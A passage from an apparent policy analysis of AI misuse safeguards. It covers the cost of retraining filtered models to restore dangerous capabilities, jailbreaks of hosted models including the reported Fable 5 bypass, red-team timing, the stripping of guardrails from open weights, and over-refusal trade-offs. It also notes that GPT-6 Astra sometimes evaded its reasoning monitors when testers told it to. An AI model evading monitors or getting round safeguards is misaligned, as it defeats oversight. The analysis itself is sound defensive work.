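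The protein study gives the objection some support, because permitted data made up for part of what the filter had removed. Maiwald and colleagues trained their largest filtered model further on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, all of which the filter would have allowed. The model's correlation on viral mutations rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63 percent of the gap to the unfiltered model. But the unfiltered model also improved with the same extra training and finished 0.091 ahead.

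Other results from the same study suggest the opposite. When the researchers removed only some families of viruses from the training data, the model became worse at those families and changed little on the rest. If knowledge of viruses were inseparable, the loss should have spread to other families, or the model should have filled the gap from the viruses it still had. The widest filter removed 42 times as many proteins as the narrowest, but it did only about 1.6 times as much damage to performance on viral proteins in a model with 650 million weights. The additional damage from wide filters was greater in larger models, so a narrow filter that seems adequate in a small model may be inadequate in a larger one.

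The objection is probably strongest for skills. A filter can find the few papers that name a particular mutation. But the ability to plan an experiment or work out why it failed comes from thousands of documents on every branch of science, and no filter could remove them all without wrecking the model. Cybersecurity is harder still, because finding a flaw in a program takes the same skill whether the goal is to repair it or exploit it. The experiments so far have mostly tested facts and text prediction, where dangerous material is easiest to separate from the rest.

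GRAM avoids part of the difficulty by removing virology as a whole instead of separating good virology from bad. The developer can then restore the subject for approved users, but everyone else with a legitimate use for it, such as a student or a doctor without special access, loses it. That may be acceptable for advanced virology, which few people need. It would be much less acceptable for cybersecurity, since so many programmers have to protect their own software.

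Average scores can nearly hide this loss. MMLU covers 57 subjects, so if each counts equally, a model that loses 20 points on virology loses only about a third of a point overall. O'Brien and colleagues avoided the worst of this problem by scoring biology separately, but they used only high-school and college biology. They left out the virology and medical genetics questions because those overlap too much with WMDP. That was a sensible way to keep the two tests distinct, but it means the score for useful biology excludes the subjects where the filter was most likely to do harm.

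An average can also conceal surviving dangerous knowledge. Suppose a filtered model still knows the answers to 20 of the 868 questions in the repaired multiple-choice test and guesses the rest. Its expected score is 26.7 percent. A model that knows nothing would average 25 percent but could easily score 26.7 by luck, so the score isn't enough to distinguish the two. If those 20 answers all concern one difficult step in making a weapon, the model may still be useful to someone who is stuck on that step.

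Averages over running text have the opposite fault and can make a large loss of ability look trivial. Roland and colleagues found that deleting a module mostly affected how well the model predicted a small number of technical terms. If 20 words in a 1,000-word passage are technical and the error on each rises by 2, the average error rises by only 0.04. Yet the model now gives each correct technical word about one-seventh of its former probability, which could make the passage useless. Testers can catch all these problems by reporting results separately for each topic, including the useful subjects closest to the dangerous one. They should also check each dangerous question that the filtered model keeps answering correctly when they reword it.

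## Working out what it would cost to bring the capability back

Maiwald and colleagues spent less than $80 on computing to retrain their filtered protein models to match unfiltered ones. Someone who checked only whether the capability was gone would have approved the filtered models before that retraining. It is more useful to measure the *restoration cost*, which is the computing, data, skill and time needed to get the capability back. How much a measure removes in practice is then a matter of degree, ranging from very little if someone can reverse it in an afternoon to nearly everything if reversing it would take a national laboratory ten years.

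### Ratings for safes and erased disks

Anyone with enough time and the right tools can open a safe, so testers measure how long that takes. The American standard for these tests is UL 687, *Burglary-Resistant Safes* (2011), published by the testing company Underwriters Laboratories (UL) and reaffirmed in 2020. A class TL-15 safe must resist hand and power tools for 15 minutes, and a TL-30 safe for 30. The toughest class listed by UL (2009), TXTL-60X6, must withstand tools, torches and explosives for an hour. The retailer Safe & Vault Store describes a household rating that requires a safe to resist one person with a hammer and crowbar for five minutes.

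The ratings also depend on where the testers attack. For an ordinary TL-30 rating they attack only the door and front face, while "X6" means they attack all six sides. A burglar who can turn the safe around may therefore need less than 30 minutes. However, the minutes are "net working time", which Safe & Vault Store says is typically a fraction of the time a professional needs for the whole job.

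Testers of AI models could report their results in the same way, giving the amount of retraining, the material they used and the kinds of attack they left out. The last item matters because a model that resists one kind of attack may still be vulnerable to another. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered language models resisted retraining but did well on biology questions when the prompt included a passage with the answer.

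Data destruction has grades too. *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), the current guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines sanitization as making access to data "infeasible for a given level of effort". A summary by Cyber Compliance Watch changes this to infeasible "regardless of the effort", which removes the limit that makes the definition practical. An office recycling its printers and an intelligence agency retiring its servers face different opponents, so they need to know how much effort each method can withstand.

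NIST defines three levels of erasing data from storage devices. *Clear* overwrites the data using the device's ordinary commands, or resets the device to its factory state, and protects against simple recovery tools. *Purge* defeats state-of-the-art laboratory techniques. *Destroy* also defeats them and leaves the device unusable, for example by shredding or burning it. The sellers of second-hand disks who only formatted them had not reached the first level.

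### How long it would take to rearm

Governments that give up nuclear weapons face the same question on a scale of years. In *Irreversibility in Nuclear Disarmament*, a study for the Swiss government, Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo (2011) argue that disarmament cannot be irreversible in the dictionary sense of impossible to undo, because a state with the materials, industry and knowledge can always rearm if it is willing to pay. They prefer the approach of the law professor Cass Sunstein, who wrote about environmental damage that the important question is "at what cost" people can reverse it. They suggest speaking of "unarmed" states instead of disarmed ones.

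At the low end of their scale, a state takes its warheads apart but keeps the assembly plants and the pits (the shaped cores of uranium or plutonium), so it could rearm quickly. At the high end, the state has also destroyed the pits, disposed of all its weapons-usable material and closed the plants that could make more. Rearming would then be slow and expensive, and other governments would probably notice in time to respond. North Korea's "disablement" of its Yongbyon site in the 2000s belongs near the low end, because it was meant to delay a restart by only about a year.

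Dilution is much harder to reverse for some weapons materials than for others. A bomb-maker would have to enrich diluted uranium again, but could separate plutonium from uranium chemically, which is far easier. The difficulty also depends on who is trying to recover the material. Plutonium at the bottom of a deep borehole would be extremely hard for a thief to reach, but the government that controlled the site could dig it up.

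Some strategists have wanted to keep rearming easy. The writer Jonathan Schell argued that disarmed states should keep the ability to rebuild their weapons, so that a state that cheated would gain no lasting advantage. The National Academy of Sciences objected that permitting weapons work would make cheating easier and harder to detect. Both sides took the question to be how hard rearming should be.

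By 2025, specialists widely accepted the idea of a scale. In *The Balance of Confidence and Feasibility in Irreversible Nuclear Disarmament*, Mayhew, Sokov and Bernstein (2025) report wide agreement that technical measures alone cannot make disarmament truly irreversible, because a determined state can recover the knowledge. They also warn that the measures that give the most confidence require the most intrusive inspections and a great deal of money.

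### The case for all or nothing

One could still argue that removal is all or nothing, because a fact is either in a model's weights or it isn't. Deeb and Roger define it this way, counting an answer as removed only if the weights reveal nothing about it. On this view, the effort needed to restore a capability measures how well a developer has hidden it or how easily it can be learned again, not whether it was removed.

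This position is reasonable for a single fact, but it works badly for capabilities, because a model can lose most but not all of its skill at a task.

The all-or-nothing test also ranks measures in the wrong order. Many disk drives encrypt everything they store, and the owner can purge one by erasing the key, a method called cryptographic erase. The encrypted data stays on the drive, so the drive fails the test, but recovering the files without the key could take longer than the age of the universe. The filtered protein models pass the test because they never learned the missing sequences, yet restoring their lost performance cost less than $80, so they offer weaker protection than the erased drive.

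Whether the information is still there affects how far to trust an estimate of the restoration cost. If a capability is only hidden, the estimate is based on the best attack tried so far, and a better one might cost a thousandth as much. If the information is missing, an attacker has to bring it in from outside, which sets a minimum cost. That minimum can be very low, as it was for the protein models, whose missing sequences were mostly public. It is high for erased drives because there are so many possible keys, provided the encryption is sound.

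A successful $80 attack shows that the capability can be restored for $80 or less, but a failed one doesn't rule that out, because a different attack might work. Maiwald and colleagues think that cheaper attacks than theirs may exist.

### What $79 buys

Engineers measure the computing used in training by counting floating-point operations, or FLOPs, each of which is a single addition or multiplication. Maiwald and colleagues use "exaFLOP" for 10¹⁸ of them. A common rule of thumb is

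training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per weight to make a prediction and about four to work out how to adjust the weights.

In the case that took the most computing, the protein model with 3 billion weights needed 3,000 to 5,000 steps of retraining to match the unfiltered model, or 0.79 to 1.31 billion tokens at 262,144 tokens a step. Maiwald and colleagues estimate the computing at 14 to 24 exaFLOPs, which agrees with the rule of thumb.

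To turn this into money, they assumed that the attacker rents an H100, a chip that many AI developers use. It can perform 989 trillion operations a second at best, and they assumed that retraining would achieve 34 percent of that:

989 × 10¹² × 0.34 × 3,600 seconds ≈ 1.21 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs per hour

The retraining would therefore take 12 to 20 hours on one chip and cost $47 to $79 at $4 an hour. On a rented machine with eight chips, it might take about two hours. A state that tries to rearm is likely to give other governments some warning, but nobody would notice this retraining.

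By the same rule, pretraining the model on about 315 billion tokens took roughly 6 × 3 billion × 315 billion operations, or 5,700 exaFLOPs. At the same speed and price, that is about 4,700 hours and $19,000. Retraining therefore cost between 0.25 and 0.42 percent as much as pretraining. This rough estimate leaves out the cost of failed runs and staff.

No protection built into these weights could force an attacker to spend more than about $19,000 on computing, because an attacker with the full collection of proteins could instead train an unfiltered model from scratch for about that much. The National Academy of Sciences used similar reasoning for surplus weapons plutonium. Under its "spent fuel standard", which Cliff and colleagues describe, the plutonium should be about as hard to use as the plutonium in used civilian reactor fuel. Making it even harder to use would add little security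 as long as the civilian stock remained.

The $79 figure may overstate the cost of recovering the capabilities that matter most. The same model recovered its performance on the mutation-ranking test for about $16 to $23. In the model with 650 million weights, recovery was slowest for a group of unclassified viruses and viruses that infect bacteria, and cost about $14 to $15. Recovery for viruses on official lists of dangerous pathogens cost about $4 to $6.

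### Ten times tougher and still cheap

O'Brien and colleagues pretrained a language model with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, which took about 22,800 exaFLOPs by the same rule. Their longest retraining used 305 million tokens and about 12.6 exaFLOPs, or 1/1,800 of the pretraining compute.

Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one such run costs $50, based on about 10 hours at $5 an hour on an H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. They worked this out from O'Brien and colleagues' report of about 17 hours on two chips, which they took to cover all four retraining runs. If each run had taken that long, it would have cost $170. But 12.6 exaFLOPs should take about 10 hours at the speed assumed above, so Maiwald and colleagues' reading is probably right.

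| | Filtered protein model | Filtered language model |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining compute (estimate) | 5,700 exaFLOPs | 22,800 exaFLOPs |
| Pretraining price (estimate) | $19,000 | $94,000 |
| Retraining compute | 14–24 exaFLOPs | 12.6 exaFLOPs (estimate) |
| Retraining as a share of pretraining | 0.25–0.42% | 0.06% |
| Retraining price | $47–79 | About $50 |
| Result | Average performance back to the unfiltered level | Still resistant, according to O'Brien and colleagues |

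Maiwald and colleagues conclude that reversing the language-model filter would cost less than $100, but an attempt costing $50 did not fully restore the capability. Even if full recovery took ten times as much retraining, the computing would cost only $500.

The filter can be more than ten times as durable as rival methods and still be cheap to attack, because each step costs so little. At $50 for 10,000 steps, a step costs half a cent, and a treatment that fails after 500 steps costs $2.50 to undo. The filter lasts at least 20 times as long, which adds at least $47.50 to the attacker's bill.

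The number of steps matters even less once the other expenses are included:

restoration cost = K + T + c × n

The total cost is K + T + cn, where K is the cost of expertise and setup, T is the cost of suitable training text, c is the price of a training step and n is the number of steps. If K is $5,000, T is $20,000 and c is $0.005, going from 500 steps to 10,000 raises the total from $25,002.50 to $25,050, or about 0.2 percent.

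But T differs between safeguards. Ordinary encyclopedia articles undid circuit breaking but not filtering, so an attacker facing circuit breaking could get the text for free and would spend about $5,000 in total. Filtering raises that total about fivefold if the attacker has to pay for specialist text, which accounts for almost all of the increase. This result matters more for assessing real attackers than the 10,000 steps.

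### What the price leaves out

The cost of suitable text is the largest uncertainty. O'Brien and colleagues note that WMDP's creators spent over $200,000 on the questions and training documents for all its subjects. They suggest that collecting good retraining data for one subject might cost tens of thousands of dollars and take a lot of expert help. Truly dangerous documents might be harder to put together. Nobody has measured how much less effective retraining would be with a cheaper, cruder collection.

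Both calculations also leave out the skill required, because they assume someone who already knows how to retrain a model and gets it right the first time. Maiwald and colleagues acknowledge that some people who might want to misuse a language model can't yet retrain one.

The cost of laboratory work should be counted separately from the cost of restoring the model. A restored model may be better at predicting mutations, but it cannot grow a virus. Someone who wanted to make one would need equipment, materials and practical experience. Maiwald and colleagues also say that no one yet has a way to translate their scores into biological risk. The laboratory requirements make an attack harder, but the attacker would face them even if the developer had done nothing, so the developer should not credit them to the safeguard. They make the safeguard look weaker, because anyone who can afford a laboratory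 can also afford the $79 needed to restore the model.

Computing prices also tend to fall. If the price of a given amount of computing halves every two years, a job that costs $79 now would cost about $10 in six years, and better methods might reduce the cost further. Any published restoration cost should therefore carry a date. The developer of an open-weight model can't strengthen copies that people have already downloaded, so a developer deciding on a release should consider what restoration will cost several years later.

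Sharing can reduce the cost much faster. Someone who restores the capability in an open-weight model can post the new weights for anyone to download, which would reduce everyone else's cost to almost nothing. Maiwald and colleagues withheld their models, their retraining code and the filtered data to avoid making misuse easier.

Restoring a capability could cost far more in a larger model, and the low costs in both studies partly reflect how small their models were. The largest Llama 3.1, with 405 billion weights and about 15 trillion training tokens, would have cost about $120 million to pretrain at the rates used above. If restoring a filtered subject took the same share of pretraining as in the protein model, it would require $300,000 to $500,000 of computing and 37 to 62 billion tokens on that subject. That is over 100 times as many tokens as O'Brien and colleagues used, and a narrow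 subject may not have that much text. Nobody has tested this estimate, and an attacker might need far less training to learn one dangerous technique.

### How the answer changes with the attacker's budget

The table gives rough judgements, based on the evidence above, for publicly downloadable models about the size of those in the experiments.

| Who wants the capability | Language model after unlearning | Language model trained without the biology | Protein model trained without viruses |
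|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who can't retrain a model | Good protection, until someone shares a restored copy | Good protection, until someone shares a restored copy | Good protection, until someone shares a restored copy |
| A skilled hobbyist with $500 | Very little | Probably good, for lack of suitable text | Very little |
| A small team with $50,000 and a biologist | Very little | Uncertain | Very little |
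| A government | Very little | Very little | Very little |

The measures differ most in the hobbyist's row. Unlearning and filtering both look secure against someone who can't retrain a model, but neither would stop a government, because it could train its own. Against attackers between those extremes, whether a measure works depends mostly on whether they can get the missing material.

A safeguard changes the outcome only for people who could afford the capability without the safeguard but not with it. If a filter raises the cost from nothing to $79, that group includes almost nobody who is serious about causing harm. If it raises the cost from $5,000 to $25,000 and makes a biologist's help necessary, the group may be much larger. A developer who wants credit for removing a capability should therefore give both costs and explain who is likely to be able to afford only the lower one.

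## Judging controls that stand between users and a capable model

The $79 retraining that restored the filtered protein models began with a copy of the weights. Customers of a hosted model don't have its weights, so the developer can leave a dangerous capability in place and try to control who can use it. OpenAI and Anthropic release their most capable models this way. They rely on refusal training, safeguard classifiers, vetted access and keeping the weights secret, each of which can fail for different reasons.

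### What each control depends on

Refusal training works only if the model recognises a harmful request however the user words it. Developers can't train on every wording, so a fair test needs kinds of prompts that were not in the training data. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes such tests for Astra, the most capable model the company had released. Half of the hostile prompts came from an attacking program that OpenAI had not used to produce training data. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that in cybersecurity tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests designed to get round its training, compared with 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

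An attacker can keep trying, though. If every attempt were independent and had the same odds, the chance that Astra refused all of n attempts would be

0.915ⁿ

which is 41 percent for 10 attempts and 7 percent for 30. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the chance of 10 refusals in a row would be about 0.5 percent. Real attempts are not independent. Attackers learn from each refusal, but a run of hostile requests also draws attention to their account. Still, a high refusal rate alone won't keep out someone persistent. OpenAI's tougher test allows for this by counting a success only if the model gives no unsafe help in any of the attempts.

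A safeguard classifier has to detect harm in the text it screens. OpenAI's threat model includes users who split a harmful project into permissible steps and spread them over several sessions or accounts. A classifier that judges one exchange at a time could allow every step. OpenAI says its monitoring now uses more context for accounts it considers high-risk.

Combining controls helps most when they fail on different requests. Suppose refusal training, an input classifier and an output classifier each miss 10 percent of harmful requests. Only 0.1 percent of those requests get past all three if their mistakes are unrelated, but 10 percent do if all three miss the same requests. OpenAI trains Astra's refusals on biology separately from its classifiers to make shared mistakes less likely. Testers should measure how often the controls fail on the same request as well as how often each one fails.

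The safety of vetted access depends on how well users are vetted and how secure their accounts are. OpenAI says its Daybreak programme for cybersecurity defenders offers Daybreak Blue access, which removes the filters that screen cybersecurity requests, and Daybreak Red, which provides a version of GPT-5.6 trained to refuse less. Anyone who takes over one of these accounts has fewer safeguards to defeat. The threats OpenAI plans for include stolen accounts and approved users who go beyond their approved purpose.

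All these controls depend on the weights staying secret. In Kerckhoffs's terms, the weights resemble a key that nobody can change, because a developer who discovers a theft can't disable the stolen copy. OpenAI encrypts its saved copies of Astra and restricts access to them. But servers have to decrypt the weights to run a model, so a developer also has to trust those servers and the people who administer them.

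### One model in two versions

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released on June 9, 2026, tested several of these controls in public. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share one underlying model, which the company considers better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity. Fable 5 went to the general public with refusal training, classifiers and later analysis of usage for signs of misuse.

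Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. Someone who gets slightly past the classifiers should reach only material in this margin, not the dangerous material beyond it. Anthropic made the margin much larger than in any earlier release, and many users complained that the safeguards were too broad. It also kept customer data for 30 days to investigate bypasses, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Before the release, government, private and internal testers had together spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards.

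Researchers at Amazon then found a way past them, known as a "jailbreak". Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities for the researchers and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, spoke by phone with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. On June 12, the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the bypass or withdraw the models, Fortune (2026) reported. An earlier Fortune (2026) article cited a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued in several calls with officials that the bypass was narrow.

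At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals from using either model. The ban also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees, because US export rules can treat giving them technology there as an export. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the directive. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

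Mythos 5 came back first. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that on June 26 the government approved it for a set of US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1, while Mythos 5 stayed with approved organisations. For a few days, only Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, was available. That order makes sense if the government cared more about who the users were than about how well each version was guarded.

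### What the new classifier does

Fable 5 returned with a new classifier that Anthropic had trained to block the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier stops the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. Blocked requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic also said that nobody had yet found a universal bypass, one that opens up a wide range of harmful behaviour. It said that making any model fully robust is "probably impossible".

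The 99 percent figure covers a single technique that Anthropic already knew about, so it doesn't predict how well the classifier will block the next one. Anthropic also says the technique produced only routine defensive work. If so, the figure measures how well the classifier blocks something that was hardly dangerous. Testers found no universal bypass in thousands of hours, which is better evidence, but Anthropic thinks someone will probably find one eventually.

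Anthropic's two accounts of the Amazon finding also differ in emphasis. On June 12, the company described a demonstration that identified a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities. On June 30, it added that the model had written exploit code in one case.

Most of the outside confirmation is reported by Anthropic itself. The company says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes a post by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". His post confirms that the government approved the model, but not that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong".

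Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, but gave no figure. If programmers sent 10 million requests a day and the classifier wrongly blocked an extra 0.5 percent, 50,000 more would go to the weaker model. Without the real numbers, outsiders can't judge whether the added protection is worth the interruptions.

### What critics and defenders drew from the suspension

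Critics of the order thought the government had overreacted to an ordinary finding. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security company Luta Security. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Moussouris called the response "way out of line" with the report. She said the researchers had asked what normal defenders would ask, and that every AI model needs to help defenders this way. Another person told Axios that the order amounted to a "de-facto licensing regime".

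Anthropic argued that if the government recalled every model with a narrow bypass, the leading developers could hardly release anything new. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in law and based on technical facts. Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* similarly concluded that US approval of the most advanced models lacked a set process. The suspension also hurt security. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported frustration across the cyber and technology industries, as companies were starting to use such models to find flaws in their own software.

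There is a reasonable case for the government's caution. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share a model, so only the safeguards kept the public from the model's full abilities. An official who hears that someone has bypassed them can't immediately know how far the bypass goes. A short suspension while testers find out is defensible, but eighteen days is harder to defend when, according to Anthropic's tests, weaker models could match the bypass's results.

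The two sides had no agreed way to say how serious a bypass was. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It proposes four criteria:

1. how far the bypass takes a user beyond existing tools;
2. how many different harmful tasks it works for;
3. how little effort it takes to turn the result into an attack;
4. how easily other people can obtain the technique.

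By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score low on the first criterion and probably the second. The criteria are sensible, but the companies drafting them have an interest in low scores for their own products. Government testers or independent laboratories should therefore do some of the scoring.

The case also exposed a weakness in Anthropic's access controls. Anthropic could shut out everyone within hours, but it couldn't shut out only the people named in the order. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised developers and their customers to consider whether they need ways to establish users' nationality. Such checks would make a future suspension more precise, but users would lose some privacy.

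### Restricting GPT-6 Astra's cyber abilities

OpenAI likewise kept Astra's most dangerous abilities from the general public. On September 1, 2026, it announced that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" cybersecurity level in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal.

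OpenAI released Astra for broad use on September 3, with tighter limits on its advanced cybersecurity abilities. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that the released version could do defensive work such as secure code review but blocked the creation of exploits. OpenAI initially limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers and planned to extend access through Daybreak Blue.

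The capability remained in the model, and users with the right access could still use it. With Daybreak Blue, Astra completed all of OpenAI's tests of finding, analysing and patching vulnerabilities. Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, reported that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, so its results were less alarming than OpenAI's classification.

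OpenAI also makes Astra stricter for accounts it considers high-risk, refusing them most requests that could serve either defence or attack. This spares other customers some unnecessary refusals, but it works only if OpenAI identifies the right accounts.

OpenAI's biology tests provide a rare measurement of the drawbacks of stricter refusals. The table shows the percentage of wrong responses the model gave without its surrounding classifiers.

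| Type of error | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe response to a severe prompt | 5.7 | 0.2 |
| Unsafe response to a prompt with both harmful and legitimate uses | 8.9 | 3.0 |
| Refusal of a harmless prompt | 1.1 | 2.2 |

Unsafe responses to severe prompts fell by a factor of almost 30, while refusals of harmless prompts doubled. OpenAI calls the increase in refusals a slight regression. How much it matters depends on how often people send each kind of prompt. If users send 10,000 harmless biology prompts for every severe one, then for each severe prompt Astra wrongly refuses 110 more harmless prompts and has a 5.5 percent chance of preventing an additional unsafe response. That is 2,000 extra refusals for each unsafe response prevented. Many people would accept this ratio to keep a dangerous pathogen out of reach, but it would be hard to justify for routine programming.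 The real ratio may differ because test prompts are not a random sample of what users ask.

### How long expert testers need

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has a red team, which attacks AI systems with permission in order to find their weaknesses. It records how long it takes to defeat a model's safeguards. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reported that this time rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months for some models. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a similar figure, a 40-fold difference in expert effort between two models released six months apart. The testers still found vulnerabilities in every system they examined.

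Protection also varied by subject. Testers needed 5 hours to get help with biological misuse but 10 minutes to get other harmful content. Davies attributes the improvement to engineering work on safeguards, not to more intelligent models. Differences in capability accounted for only about 10 percent of the variation in how well models resisted attack.

The Decoder reported that in 2026 AISI took six hours to develop a universal bypass of GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times article, also reports about six hours for OpenAI's newest chatbot. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked. The six-hour and seven-hour results come from different systems, so they don't establish a trend, but they give no sign of a second 40-fold improvement.

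These times are most useful for comparing safeguards tested under similar conditions. They are not estimates of how long an ordinary criminal would need. In earlier tests of its biology safeguards, OpenAI gave AISI unreleased prototypes, models without some of their guardrails, and access to the reasoning of its safety monitors. It also switched off some enforcement. An outsider without that help would probably need much longer. But there are many outsiders, they have no deadline, and one who succeeds can tell the rest.

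Developers can also automate the search for bypasses. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours of computing on an A100, an older AI chip, to look for universal bypasses. A bypass found this way does no harm if the developer closes it before release.

What a six-hour bypass is worth to an attacker depends on how long it keeps working:

total effort = hours per bypass × (length of campaign ÷ lifetime of each bypass)

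How quickly a developer detects and closes a bypass can matter as much as how hard the bypass was to find. Suppose a bypass takes 6 hours to find and the developer closes it after 3 days. An attacker who needs the model for 30 days has to find 10 bypasses, which takes 60 hours if each is as hard to find as the first. If the developer never notices the first bypass, the attacker needs only 6 hours.

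### Controls that open-weight models lose

Classifiers, vetting and monitoring cannot constrain someone who has downloaded a model, and that person needs to undo its refusal training only once. RAND, an American research organisation, found in 2026 that removing the safeguards from highly capable open-weight models was trivial and cheap. A May 2026 Financial Times investigation, which The Irish Times ran as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, found that people were making thousands of altered models without the original protections.

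Davies estimated that open-weight models are about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. That figure understates the difference, because someone with an altered copy can keep it indefinitely and share it. Refusal training in an open-weight model may still prevent accidents and casual misuse. But to stop people who are willing to alter the model, its developer has to rely on dangerous capabilities being missing from the weights and hard to restore.

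### When concealment is good enough

Concealment can be adequate for a hosted model if the developer can withdraw access, monitors its use and keeps the weights secure. The limits of each condition depend on the harm.

Withdrawing a user's access stops further help but doesn't take back answers the model has already given, so it protects best against harms that require help over a long period. OpenAI worries less about a single response on biology getting through, because it expects an attacker to need repeated, specific troubleshooting over many steps. By contrast, a working software exploit may be useful as soon as the model writes it, so cybersecurity controls have to stop more at the first attempt.

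Monitoring, too, is more effective against long projects. Suppose each attempt at misuse has a 2 percent chance of leading the developer to close the account. Someone who needs 5 attempts has a 90 percent chance of completing them without losing the account (0.98⁵), but someone who needs 100 has only a 13 percent chance. Opening new accounts improves the attacker's odds, unless the developer can link the accounts. The risk of being caught may also deter some people from trying.

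A developer has to keep checking that its monitoring works, because a monitor that worked on one model may miss more on the next. One of OpenAI's systems reads the reasoning Astra writes before it acts, mainly to catch unauthorised actions by the model itself. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor this way than GPT-5.6 Sol and sometimes evaded the monitors when testers told it to try. OpenAI found this mostly in tests designed to provoke it.

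How secure the weights need to be depends on who might want them. Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's research on AI and biotechnology, thinks model safeguards might stop a lone attacker but would not slow a state with a sophisticated bioweapons programme. A state may also be able to steal the weights. A developer that can't prevent this should judge the model's safety against that state as if it had published the weights.

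## Judging whether deterrence works

Some people who could get past a hosted model's controls never try, because they think they would fail or worry about the consequences of being caught. Monitoring and account bans depend on that reluctance. Deterrence is hard to measure because people who decide against an attack usually leave no trace. The best evidence about it comes from ordinary crimes that are common enough to count.

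### The deterrence calculation

Someone who weighs costs against benefits will attempt a crime if

s × G > E + q × F

where s is the chance of success, G is the gain, E is the cost of the effort, q is the chance of capture and F is the penalty. Unlike Alexander George's formula, this one gives success and capture separate probabilities.

Suppose a fraudster wants to use a hosted model to help steal customer records worth $20,000 to him. He estimates a 50 percent chance of success and a 5 percent chance of capture, values his effort at $2,000, and considers the punishment as bad as losing $40,000. His expected gain (the left-hand side) is $10,000 and his expected cost (the right-hand side) is $4,000, so he goes ahead, expecting to come out $6,000 better off. The table shows how far each measure would have to go, by itself, to make the crime unprofitable.

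| Measure | Term it changes | Value now | Break-even value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard classifiers | s, the chance of success | 50% | 20% |
| Cancelling stolen card numbers quickly | G, the gain | $20,000 | $8,000 |
| Identity checks | E, the effort (and often q) | $2,000 | $8,000 |
| Monitoring | q, the chance of capture | 5% | 20% |
| Heavier sentences | F, the penalty | $40,000 | $160,000 |

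Smaller changes can add up to the same result. If classifiers reduce s to 40 percent, identity checks raise E to $4,000, and monitoring raises q to 10 percent, both sides equal $8,000.

If a new account costs $200, even a guaranteed account ban raises the right-hand side by only $200. The table omits published misuse reports because they change only the fraudster's beliefs about s and q. They can still affect what he does, because he acts on those beliefs.

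He will also compare this crime with others. Suppose he could make $4,000 by robbing a different company. If a measure costs him more than $2,000, he will rob that company instead, and the first company's losses will fall. To stop him altogether, somebody has to make both crimes unprofitable.

### Counting attacks that never happened

*Understanding the Role of Deterrence in Counterterrorism Security* (Morral and Jackson, 2009) presents a RAND framework for judging deterrence that distinguishes three levels. Strategic deterrence makes a group less inclined to use attacks at all to reach its goals. Operational deterrence leads it to abandon a particular plan or type of attack. Tactical deterrence persuades attackers to turn back after an attack has begun. *When the Winning Move is Not to Play* (Heitzenrater, Taylor and Simpson, 2015) applies these levels to computer security.

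Morral and Jackson, quoted in E-International Relations, write that security measures at every level work mainly through what attackers believe about the benefits, drawbacks and uncertainty of an attack. Uncertainty can help the defender, because a cautious attacker who can't estimate q may stay away even if q is low. Complexity also helps, because a plan with more steps takes more resources and leaves more signs for investigators to find. A measure that raises E therefore often raises q as well.

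Morral and Jackson also consider "risk transfer", in which deterring an attack on one target increases the danger to another, which the defender may value highly. A defender who counts only attacks on the protected target would miss this added danger.

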